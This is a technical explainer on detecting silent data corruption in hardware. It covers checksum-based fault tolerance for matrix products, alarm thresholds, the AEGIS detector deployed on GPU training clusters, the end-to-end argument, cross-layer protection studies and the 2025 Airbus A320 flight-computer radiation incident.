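Each of these checks works only if the computation has a suitable property. Huang and Abraham's checksums remain valid under addition, multiplication, transposition and a few other matrix operations, but neural networks also apply functions that do not preserve sums. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so −3 and 5, which add up to 2, become 0 and 5, which add up to 5. The program therefore has to check the sums before such a function and compute new ones afterwards, which leaves the function itself unchecked. For a whole training run, nobody knows a property that distinguishes the correct final weights from slightly wrong ones and takes little computation to check.

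Even within matrix multiplication, the program may never store the result that a check needs. Many attention routines use the product of two matrices piece by piece without writing it to memory, so, as Napolean and colleagues note, a check that runs afterwards cannot read it. At ByteDance, matrix multiplication was the first kernel to go wrong on only a minority of the defective GPUs. On others, the first was an attention or expert routine. These routines also contain matrix multiplications but would need their own checks.

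This makes engineering effort the main drawback of ABFT in many programs. A lockstep processor protects a sorting program and a matrix library in the same way, but each needs its own algorithmic check. In another set of slides on certifying algorithms, Mehlhorn lists some general sources of certificates, such as pairs of optimization problems whose solutions confirm each other, but concludes that there is no easy way to design them.

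The check does not detect faults outside the operation it covers. It passes a correct product even if the program multiplied the wrong two matrices or then writes the result to the wrong address. If a control fault makes the program skip the check, the check raises no alarm. A checksum on a matrix also would not have caught the miscounted pieces of text on one of ByteDance's GPUs.

The checker can also be wrong. Khosla's analysis software raised an alarm when the difference between two sums exceeded a threshold, but it treated some non-finite results as below the threshold. The most extreme errors therefore counted as undetected, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests. An audit found the bug before publication.

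Even a correct checker depends on the hardware that runs it. Napolean and colleagues recompute suspected entries on the same GPU as the original product, so their work excludes permanent faults that corrupt both calculations identically. An operator could run the checker on another device, even a slower one, since the check needs far less arithmetic than the product. But the matrices would have to be copied to that device, adding to the data traffic that already accounts for most of the overhead.

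Because checkers are small, engineers can sometimes prove a checker's code correct even when the main program is too complicated to verify. Rizkallah did this for shortest paths in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, using proof software that checks every step of the argument. Such a proof rules out bugs in the checker's code, but a defective core could still execute that code incorrectly.

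## Setting the alarm threshold and confirming alarms

Without rounding, the two sums in a matrix check would be equal unless an error had occurred. A GPU rounds its results, and the two sums are rounded differently, so they usually differ slightly even when the hardware is working correctly. The program therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it accepts without raising an alarm.

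Suppose a computer computes each result in full but stores it to three significant digits. It multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (5.14, 6.23) and (7.36, 8.47), getting 19.86 and 23.17. It stores these as 19.9 and 23.2, which add up to 43.1. For the check, it adds up each row of the matrix, getting 11.37 and 15.83, and stores the sums as 11.4 and 15.8. Multiplying (1, 2) by these gives 43.0. The true total is 43.03, and the two computed totals differ by 0.1 even though nothing is broken.

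The tolerance in this example has to be at least 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, a fault that turned 19.9 into 20.0 would raise the difference to 0.2 and set off the alarm, but one that turned it into 19.8 would make the two sums agree exactly. BF16 keeps only two to three significant digits, so errors of this size can easily go undetected.

### Misses and false alarms

Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. Xia and colleagues measured this with a detector that doesn't use checksums. It records how much a layer changes the overall size of the numbers passing through it, then compares each GPU with the median of the others. They set a basic tolerance from fault-free training steps and tried several multiples of it. With a model of the Llama 3.2 family, the results were:

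| Tolerance | False alarms in 200 clean steps | Faults in 10 values caught, out of 48 | Faults in 100,000 values caught, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 33 | 48 | 48 |
| 1.5× | 3 | 17 | 41 |
| 2× | 1 | 17 | 41 |
| 2.5× | 0 | 17 | 41 |

The first increase in the threshold removed nine out of ten false alarms, but the detector then missed almost two-thirds of the small faults. Further increases did not cause a similar loss, so the group chose 2.5. On a second model, Qwen3, going from 1× to 1.5× removed all 17 false alarms without losing any detections. The best setting therefore depends on the model. Zero alarms in 200 steps is also consistent with an underlying alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

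Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many alarms in a large cluster. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each check 100,000 multiplications a day, a little more than one per second. They make a billion checks a day, and at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the operator gets

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

false alarms a day, or one every 86 seconds. A cluster of this size should have a real incident of silent corruption about every eight days, so there would be some 8,000 false alarms per incident. An operator who removed a GPU after every alarm would nearly always remove a healthy one. To have fewer false alarms than incidents, the rate would have to be below one in eight billion, which is too low to measure directly.

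The same 1,000 alarms a day are harmless if the system confirms each one by repeating the multiplication. Across 10,000 GPUs, that is one repeat per GPU every ten days, and each repeat takes a few milliseconds.

### Worst-case bounds

The oldest way to set a tolerance is to calculate the largest difference that rounding could cause. Khosla gives the usual rule, which raises an alarm if the difference exceeds K × u times a measure of the size of the two matrices. K is the number of terms in each entry of the product, and u is the relative size of one rounding error.

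This rule allows for every rounding error going in the same direction, but in practice most of them cancel. With 4,096 terms, the total is typically closer to 64 rounding errors (the square root of 4,096) than to 4,096. Worst-case tolerances are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual differences, according to *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026), and checks that use them miss most of the faults they could otherwise catch.

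The rule's derivation also requires K × u to be at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, but about 4 in FP16 and 32 in BF16, so the rule gives no valid tolerance in either 16-bit format.

According to Khosla's summary, Ma and colleagues' check raised false alarms on healthy servers in BF16, so they tested it in 32-bit arithmetic, where it missed the corruption on 14 of their 15 defective servers. They attribute the misses to errors too small to distinguish from rounding. They conclude that repeating the computation may be the best way to detect corruption reliably, and suggest adding a spare group of machines that repeats the work of a different group at each training step and compares the gradients.

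### Variance-based thresholds

Gao and colleagues estimate how large the difference is likely to be from the average and spread of the numbers in each matrix. For one row of A, their tolerance is

T = e × [ N|μ_A| Σ|μ_k| + 2.5 √(N μ_A² Σσ_k² + N² σ_A² Σμ_k²) + 2.5 √N σ_A √(Σσ_k²) ].

N is the number of columns in B. The row of A has mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, row k of B has mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, and each Σ sums over the rows of B. The first term covers the part of the difference that comes from the means. The other two cover random variation, which partly cancels and so grows more slowly as the matrix gets wider. If all these means are zero, only the last term remains.

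To save time, the program uses an upper bound on each row's standard deviation instead of calculating it exactly. The variance σ² is at most (maximum − μ)(μ − minimum), so the program needs only the row's maximum, minimum and mean μ.

The factor e is the largest relative difference between the two sums on healthy hardware, and it must be measured for each type of chip. Gao and colleagues recommend 100,000 trials and a safety margin of 20%. For BF16 on NVIDIA's H100, they set e to 0.008. V-ABFT therefore also relies on calibration, but the same value of e works for many kinds of data.

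In BF16 tests on the H100, V-ABFT's tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual difference, depending on matrix size, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for A-ABFT, an earlier statistical method. V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials with each type of data and number format. That result is compatible with a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 false alarms a day in the cluster described above.

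For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, V-ABFT caught every flip in exponent bits 4 to 7 and at least 96% of flips in bit 3. It caught 68% of flips in bit 2 with one type of data and none with another. Flips in bit 2 cause smaller errors, changing a number by a factor of 16, compared with 256 for bit 3. V-ABFT made matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, take 12% longer on average. Computing the tolerance accounted for less than two percentage points of that increase.

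### Calibration from clean runs

The third approach is to run many multiplications on healthy hardware and set the tolerance just above the differences that appear. Khosla did this for BF16 in October 2026, aiming for one false alarm per million multiplications. The program compared each of a product's 4,096 rows separately, so the false alarm rate per row had to be 4,096 times lower, about one in four billion.

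Khosla ran 20,000 multiplications on a single NVIDIA T4 GPU, which gave about 80 million row differences. This is far too few to observe an event that happens once in four billion rows, so he fitted a standard statistical model of extreme values to the largest 1% of the differences and extrapolated. The resulting tolerance was 3.14 × 10⁻⁶, relative to the size of the numbers in the row. A fit to the largest 0.1% gave a tolerance 6% higher.

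The extrapolation probably underestimates the false-alarm rate, though these fits do not show it. In an earlier run of 2,000 clean multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the tolerance and would have caused a false alarm. At the intended rate of one in a million, the chance of any false alarm in 2,000 multiplications is only 0.2%.

Before collecting any data, Khosla decided that the check should catch at least 90% of single exponent flips, but it caught 304 of 400, or 76%. It also missed all 600 samples with flips in the three lowest mantissa bits, whether one, two or four bits had flipped. A slightly lower tolerance would not help, because these flips changed the row sums by less than rounding sometimes does.

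Some exponent flips were missed even in the highest bits, which change a number the most, probably because these flips were from 1 to 0. A flip from 0 to 1 can make an entry billions of times larger, but a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it to almost nothing, so the row sum changes by only the size of the original entry.

The check caught 73% to 81% of single sign changes in sums of 512 to 8,192 terms, with no trend by length, because the rounding differences and the effect of a flip shrank together relative to the size of the row as the sums grew longer. All these figures come from one GPU model, random matrices and flips in the finished matrix product. Khosla warns against using the same tolerance on other hardware.

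### Exact checks on integers

Rounding does not affect integers, so a check on an integer product can require exact equality. Operators often convert trained models to 8-bit integers to save memory, and GPUs add up the products of these integers in 32 bits. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* describes SProbe, a checker for such products. It picks a random number α and multiplies the entries of each row by 1, α, α² and so on before adding them. If the errors in a row are e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, the check compares

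e₀ + e₁α + e₂α² + …

with zero. For a row of N entries, this expression can be zero for at most N − 1 values of α, and SProbe chooses α from about 2⁶¹ values. (It works with remainders after division by a prime number of that size, which keeps the powers from growing too large.) With three independent choices of α and rows of 16,384 entries, the chance of missing an error is below 2⁻¹⁴¹, whatever the pattern of errors.

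SProbe has no tolerance to set, so only a fault or bug in the checker can cause a false alarm. It caught all 560 error patterns in its main tests. It rereads the matrices after the multiplication, which takes 49% as long as the multiplication itself for 16,384 × 16,384 matrices and 11% as long for 65,536 × 65,536 matrices. Most training uses floating-point numbers, so SProbe is mainly suited to running models that are already trained.

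### A quick check first, then a replay

When false alarms are unavoidable, a detector can use a low-overhead test to find suspicious results and an exact test to confirm them. Altenbernd and colleagues flag suspicious changes to the model's weights and then recompute the latest training step. Xia and colleagues also replay the whole step after an alarm, and their full system, which includes other protections, slows training by 1.7% to 6.8%. Their tests switched off fault injection during the replay, so the second result was always correct, but a GPU with a permanent fault could produce another wrong result.

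AEGIS, the detector built by Lei and colleagues, repeats much less. It makes a quick check immediately after an operation. If the result looks suspicious, AEGIS saves just enough data to repeat part of the operation and queues the replay. The replay runs when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs, or in a short slot at the end of the training step. AEGIS reports an incident only if the two results differ in at least one bit. This comparison requires training to be deterministic.

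For most matrix multiplications, AEGIS saves only the row of A with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the product, because B holds the model's weights and stays in memory. Recomputing one row out of 4,096 takes 1/4,096 of the original arithmetic. When the program computes the gradients for the weights, both inputs may soon disappear from memory, so AEGIS uses row and column checksums to narrow down where the error is and saves one row of A, one column of B and the entries of the product that it needs.

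AEGIS takes its checksums from the accumulators, the circuits where a GPU adds up each entry in 32-bit precision before rounding it to BF16. In the example with three significant digits, it would add 19.86 and 23.17 instead of 19.9 and 23.2, which gives 43.03. The other sum is also 43.03 if the computer doesn't round 11.37 and 15.83 either, so an error of 0.1 is obvious.

Lei and colleagues compared checksums taken before and after rounding to BF16 by injecting errors as large as the typical rounding difference in the 32-bit checksums. The 32-bit checksums, taken before rounding, caught 98% of these errors. Checksums of the rounded results caught none, and caught every error only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking afterward. But the check has to run inside the multiplication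 routine, so the routine must be modified.

### A check for attention

AEGIS checks attention with a property that requires no extra multiplication. In attention, each word receives a weighted average of numbers from other words. The weights form a matrix P with one row per word, and each row sums to 1. The output is O = PV, where the matrix V contains the numbers being averaged. The backward pass takes the gradient of the output, dO, and computes the gradient of V as dV = PᵀdO, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped.

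Let 1 be a column of ones, so that multiplying by 1ᵀ on the left adds up each column of a matrix. Then

1ᵀdV = 1ᵀPᵀdO = (P1)ᵀdO = 1ᵀdO.

The last step works because P1 contains the row sums of P, which are all 1. The column sums of dV must therefore equal those of dO.

For example, let P have rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), and let dO be the column (2, 3). The first entry of dV is 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3 and the second is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2. The entries of dO and dV both add up to 5. If a fault changes 0.6 to 0.5, the second entry of dV falls to 1.7 and its total to 4.7.

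The check also covers part of the forward pass. To save memory, the usual attention routine stores only one scaling number for each row of P and recomputes the row in the backward pass. If a fault in the forward pass changes the scaling number, the recomputed row no longer adds up to 1. However, if the same error occurs in both passes, the row still adds up to 1 and the check misses the error. The check also does not test whether the forward pass multiplied P by V correctly.

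### Fingerprints, moving tolerances and warnings

Training software often recomputes intermediate results in the backward pass, and SpareTrain also uses this recomputation to check for errors. AEGIS uses XOR to reduce the original and recomputed results to short fingerprints, in which each bit is 1 if an odd number of values have a 1 in that position. Two correct results have identical fingerprints, so the comparison needs no tolerance. When several operations follow one another, AEGIS compares only the last result, because an earlier error will normally change that result.

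An XOR fingerprint stays the same if the same bit flips in two values, so it misses some errors. Xia and colleagues therefore add a second fingerprint that also depends on each value's position.

AEGIS adjusts its checksum tolerance during training because rounding differences grow and shrink with the numbers in the model. It raises the tolerance after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and lowers it after a period without alarms. This limits the number of replays, but a faulty GPU's first error also raises the tolerance, which makes its next errors harder to detect. Xia and colleagues avoid this by excluding steps that caused an alarm from the history they use to set the tolerance.

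AEGIS also compares GPUs that do the same kind of work on different data. It issues a warning if one GPU's checksum difference is far above the group's 90th percentile, for example a million times higher. A warning is only a hint, and AEGIS counts it separately from confirmed incidents.

### What AEGIS found in production

AEGIS detected 18 incidents, caused by 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours, and Lei and colleagues report that it slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a training loss of NaN. Comparing fingerprints found 12 of the 18, and the algorithmic checks and warnings found the other six. AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of operations, while the fingerprints covered more types of operation, so checksums are not necessarily less useful.

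Sampling kept the overhead down. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs with every check switched on, row checksums slowed training by at most 2.1%, and row and column checksums together slowed it by at most 2.6%. These figures are much lower than most overheads measured for separate checksum programs, mainly because AEGIS computes its sums while the data is still on the chip.

For the 60-day job on 10,000 GPUs, an overhead of 0.86% is about 124,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 per expected incident. SpareTrain would need at least 60,000 GPU-hours per incident, and a duplicate cluster about two million, though both check everything rather than a sample.

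Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines known to have produced silent corruption, running a training job ten times on each. AEGIS caught all eight, although no single check caught them all. The manufacturer's diagnostics took hours and caught two. All eight machines had passed offline tests before entering service, which biased the comparison against the diagnostics. The comparison may also have favoured AEGIS if AEGIS had found some of these machines in the first place. The sample is also small, since a detector that catches only 70% of faulty machines would catch all eight about one time in 17.

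AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. That is plausible, but even if the incident rate had stayed constant, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The warnings were less reliable than the confirmed reports. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs whose faults engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but offline tests found nothing wrong with it. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when the numbers in a model are still unusual, and the remaining one is unexplained.

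A software bug caused one alarm. The training program had read invalid input and written outside the memory reserved for a result, so the recomputed result did not match the first.

### What AEGIS can miss

The engineers know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, which they found by investigating a failed job. Its error occurred outside the model's main layers, which are the only part AEGIS checks. To look for other misses, the engineers regularly repeated whole training jobs and compared the losses, which matched. This is strong evidence that there were no other misses if the losses agreed to the last bit, but weak evidence if they only looked the same, because Ma and colleagues saw nearly identical losses on servers whose weights were drifting apart.

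Sampling makes isolated errors easy to miss. If AEGIS checks a share s of the multiplications and a GPU makes n errors, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 10%, the chance is 88% for 20 errors but only 10% for a single error. This may be one reason why all the incidents AEGIS detected came from GPUs that went wrong repeatedly rather than from one-off events such as particle strikes.

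Confirmation by replay can miss faults that repeat. AEGIS relies on weights already in the GPU's memory, so the replay appears to run on the same GPU as the original operation. If the GPU makes the same error again, the two results match and AEGIS dismisses a genuine alarm as rounding. Lei and colleagues observed only inconsistent faults, and one GPU went wrong in only one of 50 identical training runs. However, a detector of this kind would be less likely to find consistent faults, so their absence from the results does not show that they are rare.

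The evidence also comes from a single company, ByteDance, and from the same fleet as the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined. ByteDance had already rewritten its training software to be deterministic. Without that change, a team could not use fingerprints or exact replays.

One of the eight faulty machines had a memory fault. The GPU saved a number during the forward pass, and one bit had changed when it read the number back in the backward pass. ECC should correct a single flipped bit, but it did not react, and Lei and colleagues suspect ECC itself failed. The bit may instead have flipped on the way to or from memory, where the check bits did not cover it. AEGIS detected the error because the recomputed result had a different fingerprint.

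## Choosing the layer for each check

ECC did not detect the flipped bit on the GPU, but AEGIS caught the error by comparing results at a higher layer. A check near the top of a system can catch errors from every layer beneath it, so a designer may wonder whether the lower layers need checks. Network engineers debated the same question around 1980, when deciding how reliable a network should be.

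### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network software, which sends it in packets to B, where another part of the program writes it to disk. Either disk may return wrong data, and software on either computer may make a mistake while copying. A processor or its memory may have a transient error, the network may change, lose or repeat a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

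A designer could protect each step separately, but only correct programs would protect against software mistakes, and the file-transfer programmer does not write all the software involved. Saltzer and colleagues suggest a single check at the end instead. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. After the transfer, the program on B reads the file back from B's disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the checksums differ, the transfer starts again. Two failures in a row suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

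Suppose the network now guarantees that every packet arrives intact. This removes one threat, but the program still needs the final check to catch the others. With that check, a better network makes the transfer restart less often but doesn't affect whether the file is finally correct. The end-to-end argument is that only the application can confirm the final result, and that checks at lower levels are worth having only if they improve performance.

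A fault at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed what can happen without a final check. Several local networks there were connected by gateway computers, and a checksum protected each packet between gateways. Programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it copied between two areas of its memory, so a file of 100,000 bytes had roughly a 10% chance of damage each time it passed through. People repeatedly transferred the source code of an operating system through this gateway, and the owners of the damaged files had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

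The packet checksums worked as designed but missed the damage, because each gateway computed a new checksum for the data it was about to send, including the swapped bytes. An end-to-end checksum would have caught the damage if it had depended on the order of the bytes. A plain sum stays the same when two bytes change places, just as casting out nines misses two swapped digits.

The argument also applies to confirmations. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message. These notices were of little use to applications, because the receiving computer could still fail before acting on the message, and only the receiving program could confirm that it had done the work.

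### The case for checking lower down

Saltzer and colleagues see a use for checks in lower layers because they can reduce retransmission. They consider a network that loses one message in 100. If the program checks only the complete file and resends all of it after a failure, a file of n packets arrives intact with probability 0.99ⁿ and needs 1/0.99ⁿ attempts on average, which is 2.7 attempts for 100 packets and about 23,000 for 1,000 packets. If the sender instead resends only the lost packets, 1,000 packets take about 1,010 transmissions. The packet check need not be perfect, because the final check will catch the occasional error that gets through.

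The same arithmetic applies to long computations. The 60-day training job on 10,000 GPUs should have about 7.4 detected incidents of silent corruption. If incidents are independent, the chance of a run with none is e^(−7.4), or about one in 1,600. An operator who checked only the finished model and restarted after any error would in practice never finish, so the checks have to come early enough to limit the lost work.

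Training also lacks a reliable end-to-end check. The file-transfer program can compare its result with the original file, but nobody has a correct copy of the final weights. Tests of the finished model can show that it performs badly, but they can't show whether a hardware error changed it slightly. A designer therefore has to check individual operations for much of the job.

Checks at lower layers also make a fault easier to find. A comparison inside one processor identifies that processor immediately, while a wrong checksum on a file shows only that something went wrong between two disks. A jump in the training loss could come from any of thousands of GPUs. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers took several hours to several days to trace each of the 37 interruptions.

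Checks at lower layers also protect programs that nobody will rewrite. An operator may run thousands of programs, some of them without source code, and ECC or a lockstep processor protects them all. The disadvantage, as Saltzer and colleagues note, is that applications that do not need the protection also bear its overhead.

### Comparing the layers by experiment

These arguments are not enough to decide how much protection to put at each layer of a particular processor. In *Tolerating Soft Errors in Processor Cores Using CLEAR*, Cheng, Mirkhani and colleagues (2017) measured this for bit flips caused by radiation. They combined ten methods of detecting or correcting errors with four hardware recovery methods, which gave 586 workable combinations across the circuit, logic, architecture, software and algorithm layers.

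They tested a small in-order core, which executes instructions in program order, and a larger out-of-order core, which can start an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready. They flipped more than nine million bits in the cores' flip-flops, the circuits that hold single bits inside a processor, while running up to 18 test programs to completion. They left out memory, which usually has ECC, and the logic between flip-flops, which radiation affects much less. They produced a full chip layout of each protected design to measure its area and energy.

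The group measured protection by dividing the number of wrong outputs without the method by the number with it, then dividing the result by γ, a correction for the extra radiation that a larger or slower design receives. For example, duplicated instructions (EDDI) caught 98.7% of the errors that would have caused silent corruption. That alone would reduce silent corruption by a factor of 1/0.013, or about 77. But the program took 2.1 times as long to run, which gave particles more time to strike, so the corrected improvement was about 38-fold.

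The table shows what each method achieved alone. The figures are for the in-order core, except those for the checker core, which the group tested only with the out-of-order core.

| Layer | Method | Extra energy | Reduction in silent corruption | Clock cycles before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Flip-flops hardened against radiation | Up to 22.4% | Up to 5,000-fold | None, the bit does not flip |
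| Logic | Parity bits for groups of flip-flops | Up to 23.1% | Over 100,000-fold | 1 |
| Architecture | Hardware check on the flow of data and instructions | 7.3% | 1.2-fold | 15 |
| Architecture | Small checker core | 16.3% | 19-fold | 128 |
| Software | Duplicated instructions | 110% | 38-fold | 287,000 |
| Software | Check on the order of instruction blocks | 40.6% | 1.5-fold | 6.2 million |
| Algorithm | Checksums that correct errors | 1.4% | 4.3-fold | Not applicable |
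| Algorithm | Checks that only detect errors | 24% | 3.5-fold | 9.6 million |

The figures for hardening and parity are ranges because a designer can choose how many flip-flops to protect. The detection times for software and algorithmic checks may be shorter in practice, but they are still far longer than parity's. At the in-order core's clock speed of 2 GHz, 9.6 million cycles take about five milliseconds. A core can undo only its most recent instructions, so it can recover by itself from a parity mismatch but not from a checksum mismatch found millions of cycles after the error.

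The best combination for general use was hardened flip-flops, parity and hardware recovery. The designer protects flip-flops in order of how often their errors damage the output, stopping when the design reaches its target. The designer hardens a flip-flop if the core could not undo its errors because the wrong value might already be in memory. The others get parity if the check fits into the clock cycle. When a parity check fails, the core discards its unfinished instructions and executes them again.

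This combination reduced silent corruption 50-fold. It used 2.1% more energy on the out-of-order core and 6.1% more on the in-order core, without slowing either. Hardening alone achieved the same reduction but used 3.1% and 7.3% more energy, respectively. A designer might well accept the difference of about one percentage point to avoid adding parity and recovery circuits.

Protection added little energy use because silent corruption came from only some of the flip-flops, 36% in the out-of-order core and 60% in the in-order core. The out-of-order core already had most of the circuits for discarding and repeating instructions, so recovery added 0.01% to its energy use, compared with 1.8% for the simpler core. On the in-order core, reducing silent corruption 500-fold instead of 50-fold raised the extra energy only from 6.1% to 6.7%, while protecting every flip-flop raised it to 17.9%.

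### Are higher layers cheaper?

A check at a higher layer can add more overhead than one lower down, although engineers often assume the opposite because more information about the task is available higher up. Error-correcting checksums added 1.4% to energy use, but they could be applied to only three of the test programs. For the other programs that had an algorithmic check, the check could only detect errors, and in some of them it was complicated enough to add 57% to the running time. Duplicating instructions more than doubled energy use, far more than hardening required for the same protection.

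No software or algorithmic method reached a 50-fold reduction alone, so a designer with that target needs some protection in the circuits. When the group added error-correcting checksums to the hardening and parity, the extra energy needed for a 50-fold reduction fell from 6.1% to 3.1% on the in-order core, but only from 2.1% to 1.9% on the out-of-order core. These savings require a chip that runs mainly matrix operations, because on a general-purpose chip the flip-flops that checksums would cover still need protection whenever another program runs.

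The CLEAR results have limits for data centres. An operator who buys finished GPUs cannot harden their flip-flops, however little energy that would take. The study also covers only bit flips in flip-flops. Like ECC, hardened flip-flops and parity cannot detect a result that was already wrong before it reached them, so they would not have caught core 59's errors. Designers choose which flip-flops to protect by running test programs, so a different program may rely on unprotected ones.

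### Program-level detectors

A team that can change a program but not the processor can check selected values instead of duplicating every instruction. Hari, Adve and Naeimi (2012), in *Low-cost Program-level Detectors for Reducing Silent Data Corruptions*, identified the sections of six programs where bit flips caused most of the silent corruption. They then added checks on values that accumulate or stay in use for a long time.

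Suppose a loop reads 1,000 numbers of 8 bytes each, adding 1 to a counter and 8 to a memory address at each step. At the end, the address should be 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 bytes past its starting point. If a bit flip changes the counter or the address during the loop, the error usually persists to the end, so one comparison there can replace a thousand inside the loop. Only the instructions that such checks do not cover then need to be duplicated.

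This approach cut silent corruption by 90% while adding an average of 12% to the running time, compared with 30% for duplication alone. Removing all the silent corruption found in the tests added 27%, compared with 51% for duplication alone. This approach therefore needed more extra time to remove the last tenth of the errors (15 percentage points) than the first nine-tenths (12 points).

Cheng and colleagues had much less success with similar checks, which tested whether data values stayed within their usual range and whether loop counters and addresses were valid. These checks added 15.6% to the running time and reduced silent corruption by only a third. The two studies used different programs, processors and checks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

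Where researchers inject errors also affects such results. On five programs, the checks tested by Cheng and colleagues appeared to reduce silent corruption 4.8-fold when bits were flipped in the registers that programs use, but only 1.6-fold when they were flipped in flip-flops throughout the core. A basic form of instruction duplication had a detection rate of 100% when bits were flipped in program variables as they were written, and 86% when they were flipped in flip-flops. Other kinds of injection made some methods look worse than they were. A published overhead for a software check is therefore hard to compare with one for a hardware check unless both studies injected errors at the same level.

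### Working out a mixed design

Few programs consist entirely of operations with a good algorithmic check. A designer can protect the matrix products with ABFT and the rest, such as counting, sorting and deciding which branch to take, by replication. If a share f of the running time has an algorithmic check with overhead a, and the remainder has replication with overhead d, the total overhead is

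f × a + (1 − f) × d.

Suppose matrix products take 90% of the running time and their check adds 2%, while the designer duplicates the other 10% in full. The total is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.018 + 0.1 = 0.118,

or 11.8%. The tenth of the program without an algorithmic check accounts for 85% of the overhead. Halving the overhead of the matrix check would save only 0.9 percentage points. Finding an algorithmic check for half of the remaining code, also at 2%, would save 4.9 points and bring the total down to 6.9%.

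The balance depends on how well the team implements each part. AEGIS kept the overhead of its row checksums to about 2% by computing them inside the multiplication. If a separate program rereads the matrices and adds 14%, the matrix check adds 12.6 points and becomes the larger part of the total overhead. Duplication can also add well under 100%; in SpareTrain it added 3% to 14%.

Evidence from ByteDance suggests that errors are not spread evenly over the running time. On most of its defective GPUs, the first kernel to go wrong was not matrix multiplication. Leaving the last 10% unprotected to keep the overhead at 1.8% would be reasonable only if errors were spread evenly.

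Errors can also go undetected between the two kinds of protection. If a number changes after the matrix check but before the duplicated code reads it, both copies will use the same wrong number. The program can detect this change by keeping the checksums and testing the matrix again after the next stage loads it.

### A software remedy for a radiation problem

The choice of layer is different for equipment already in use, because replacing hardware usually takes longer than changing software. Airbus faced this choice in November 2025 with the flight-control computers of its A320 family.

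On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to US investigators' text reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings.

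On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to install "software and/or hardware protection". EASA, the European aviation regulator, issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) the same day. It required airlines to modify every affected ELAC B L104 computer, or replace it with the approved ELAC B L103+, before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without being commanded and load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

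L104 and L103+ are software versions. AeroMorning, citing the Airbus alert to airlines, reports that ELAC B hardware had the weakness when running L104 but not when running earlier software. Radiation could presumably still flip bits in computers running the earlier software, but those flips did not create the same danger.

According to the trade publication ch-aviation, newer units needed only a return to the previous software, which took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed a hardware change. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) is consistent with this account, since it lists both versions in a form that can load new software and a form that cannot. Neither Airbus nor EASA gave the number of aircraft in each group, so the official documents confirm a software remedy but do not show that it was enough for most of the fleet. The work was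 quick, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft left to modify.

The cause is less certain than the remedy. EASA's directive does not mention radiation and describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The SCSC Newsletter (2026), a publication on safety-critical systems, reports that the US investigation was still open in May 2026. It attributes the problem to a software release that was vulnerable to single flipped bits. If that is right, the weakness was partly a design fault shared by every computer with L104.

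### A decision table

The table suggests where to start for each part of a system. "Immediate masking" means the output must stay correct without a pause for recovery.

| Main fault expected | Workload | Immediate masking | Access to source code | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits in memory | Any | Yes | Not needed | ECC |
| Flipped bits in a processor that the team is designing | Any | No, a pause of some cycles is acceptable | Not needed | Hardened flip-flops and parity, with hardware recovery |
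| Flipped bits in a processor that the team has bought | General programs | No | Needed | Program-level detectors, and duplicated instructions elsewhere |
| Failure of one processor, whatever the cause | Control of a vehicle or machine | Yes | Not needed | TMR, or self-checking pairs with a spare |
| Defective arithmetic in one device | Mostly matrix products | No | Needed | Checksums on the products, and replication of the rest on another device |
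| Defective arithmetic in one device | Varied programs that give repeatable results | No | Not needed | Replicated processes on separate machines |
| Damage during storage or transfer | Files and messages | No | Needed for the application | End-to-end checksum and retry |
| Design fault | Problems whose answers are easy to check | No | Needed if the program must return a certificate | A checker with a different design |

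Most systems need checks at more than one layer. A training cluster, for example, needs ECC for its memory, checksums for its matrix products, and an end-to-end checksum on every saved copy of the model. A system that must mask errors immediately usually needs hardware to do it, because most software checks detect an error only after the program has used the wrong value.

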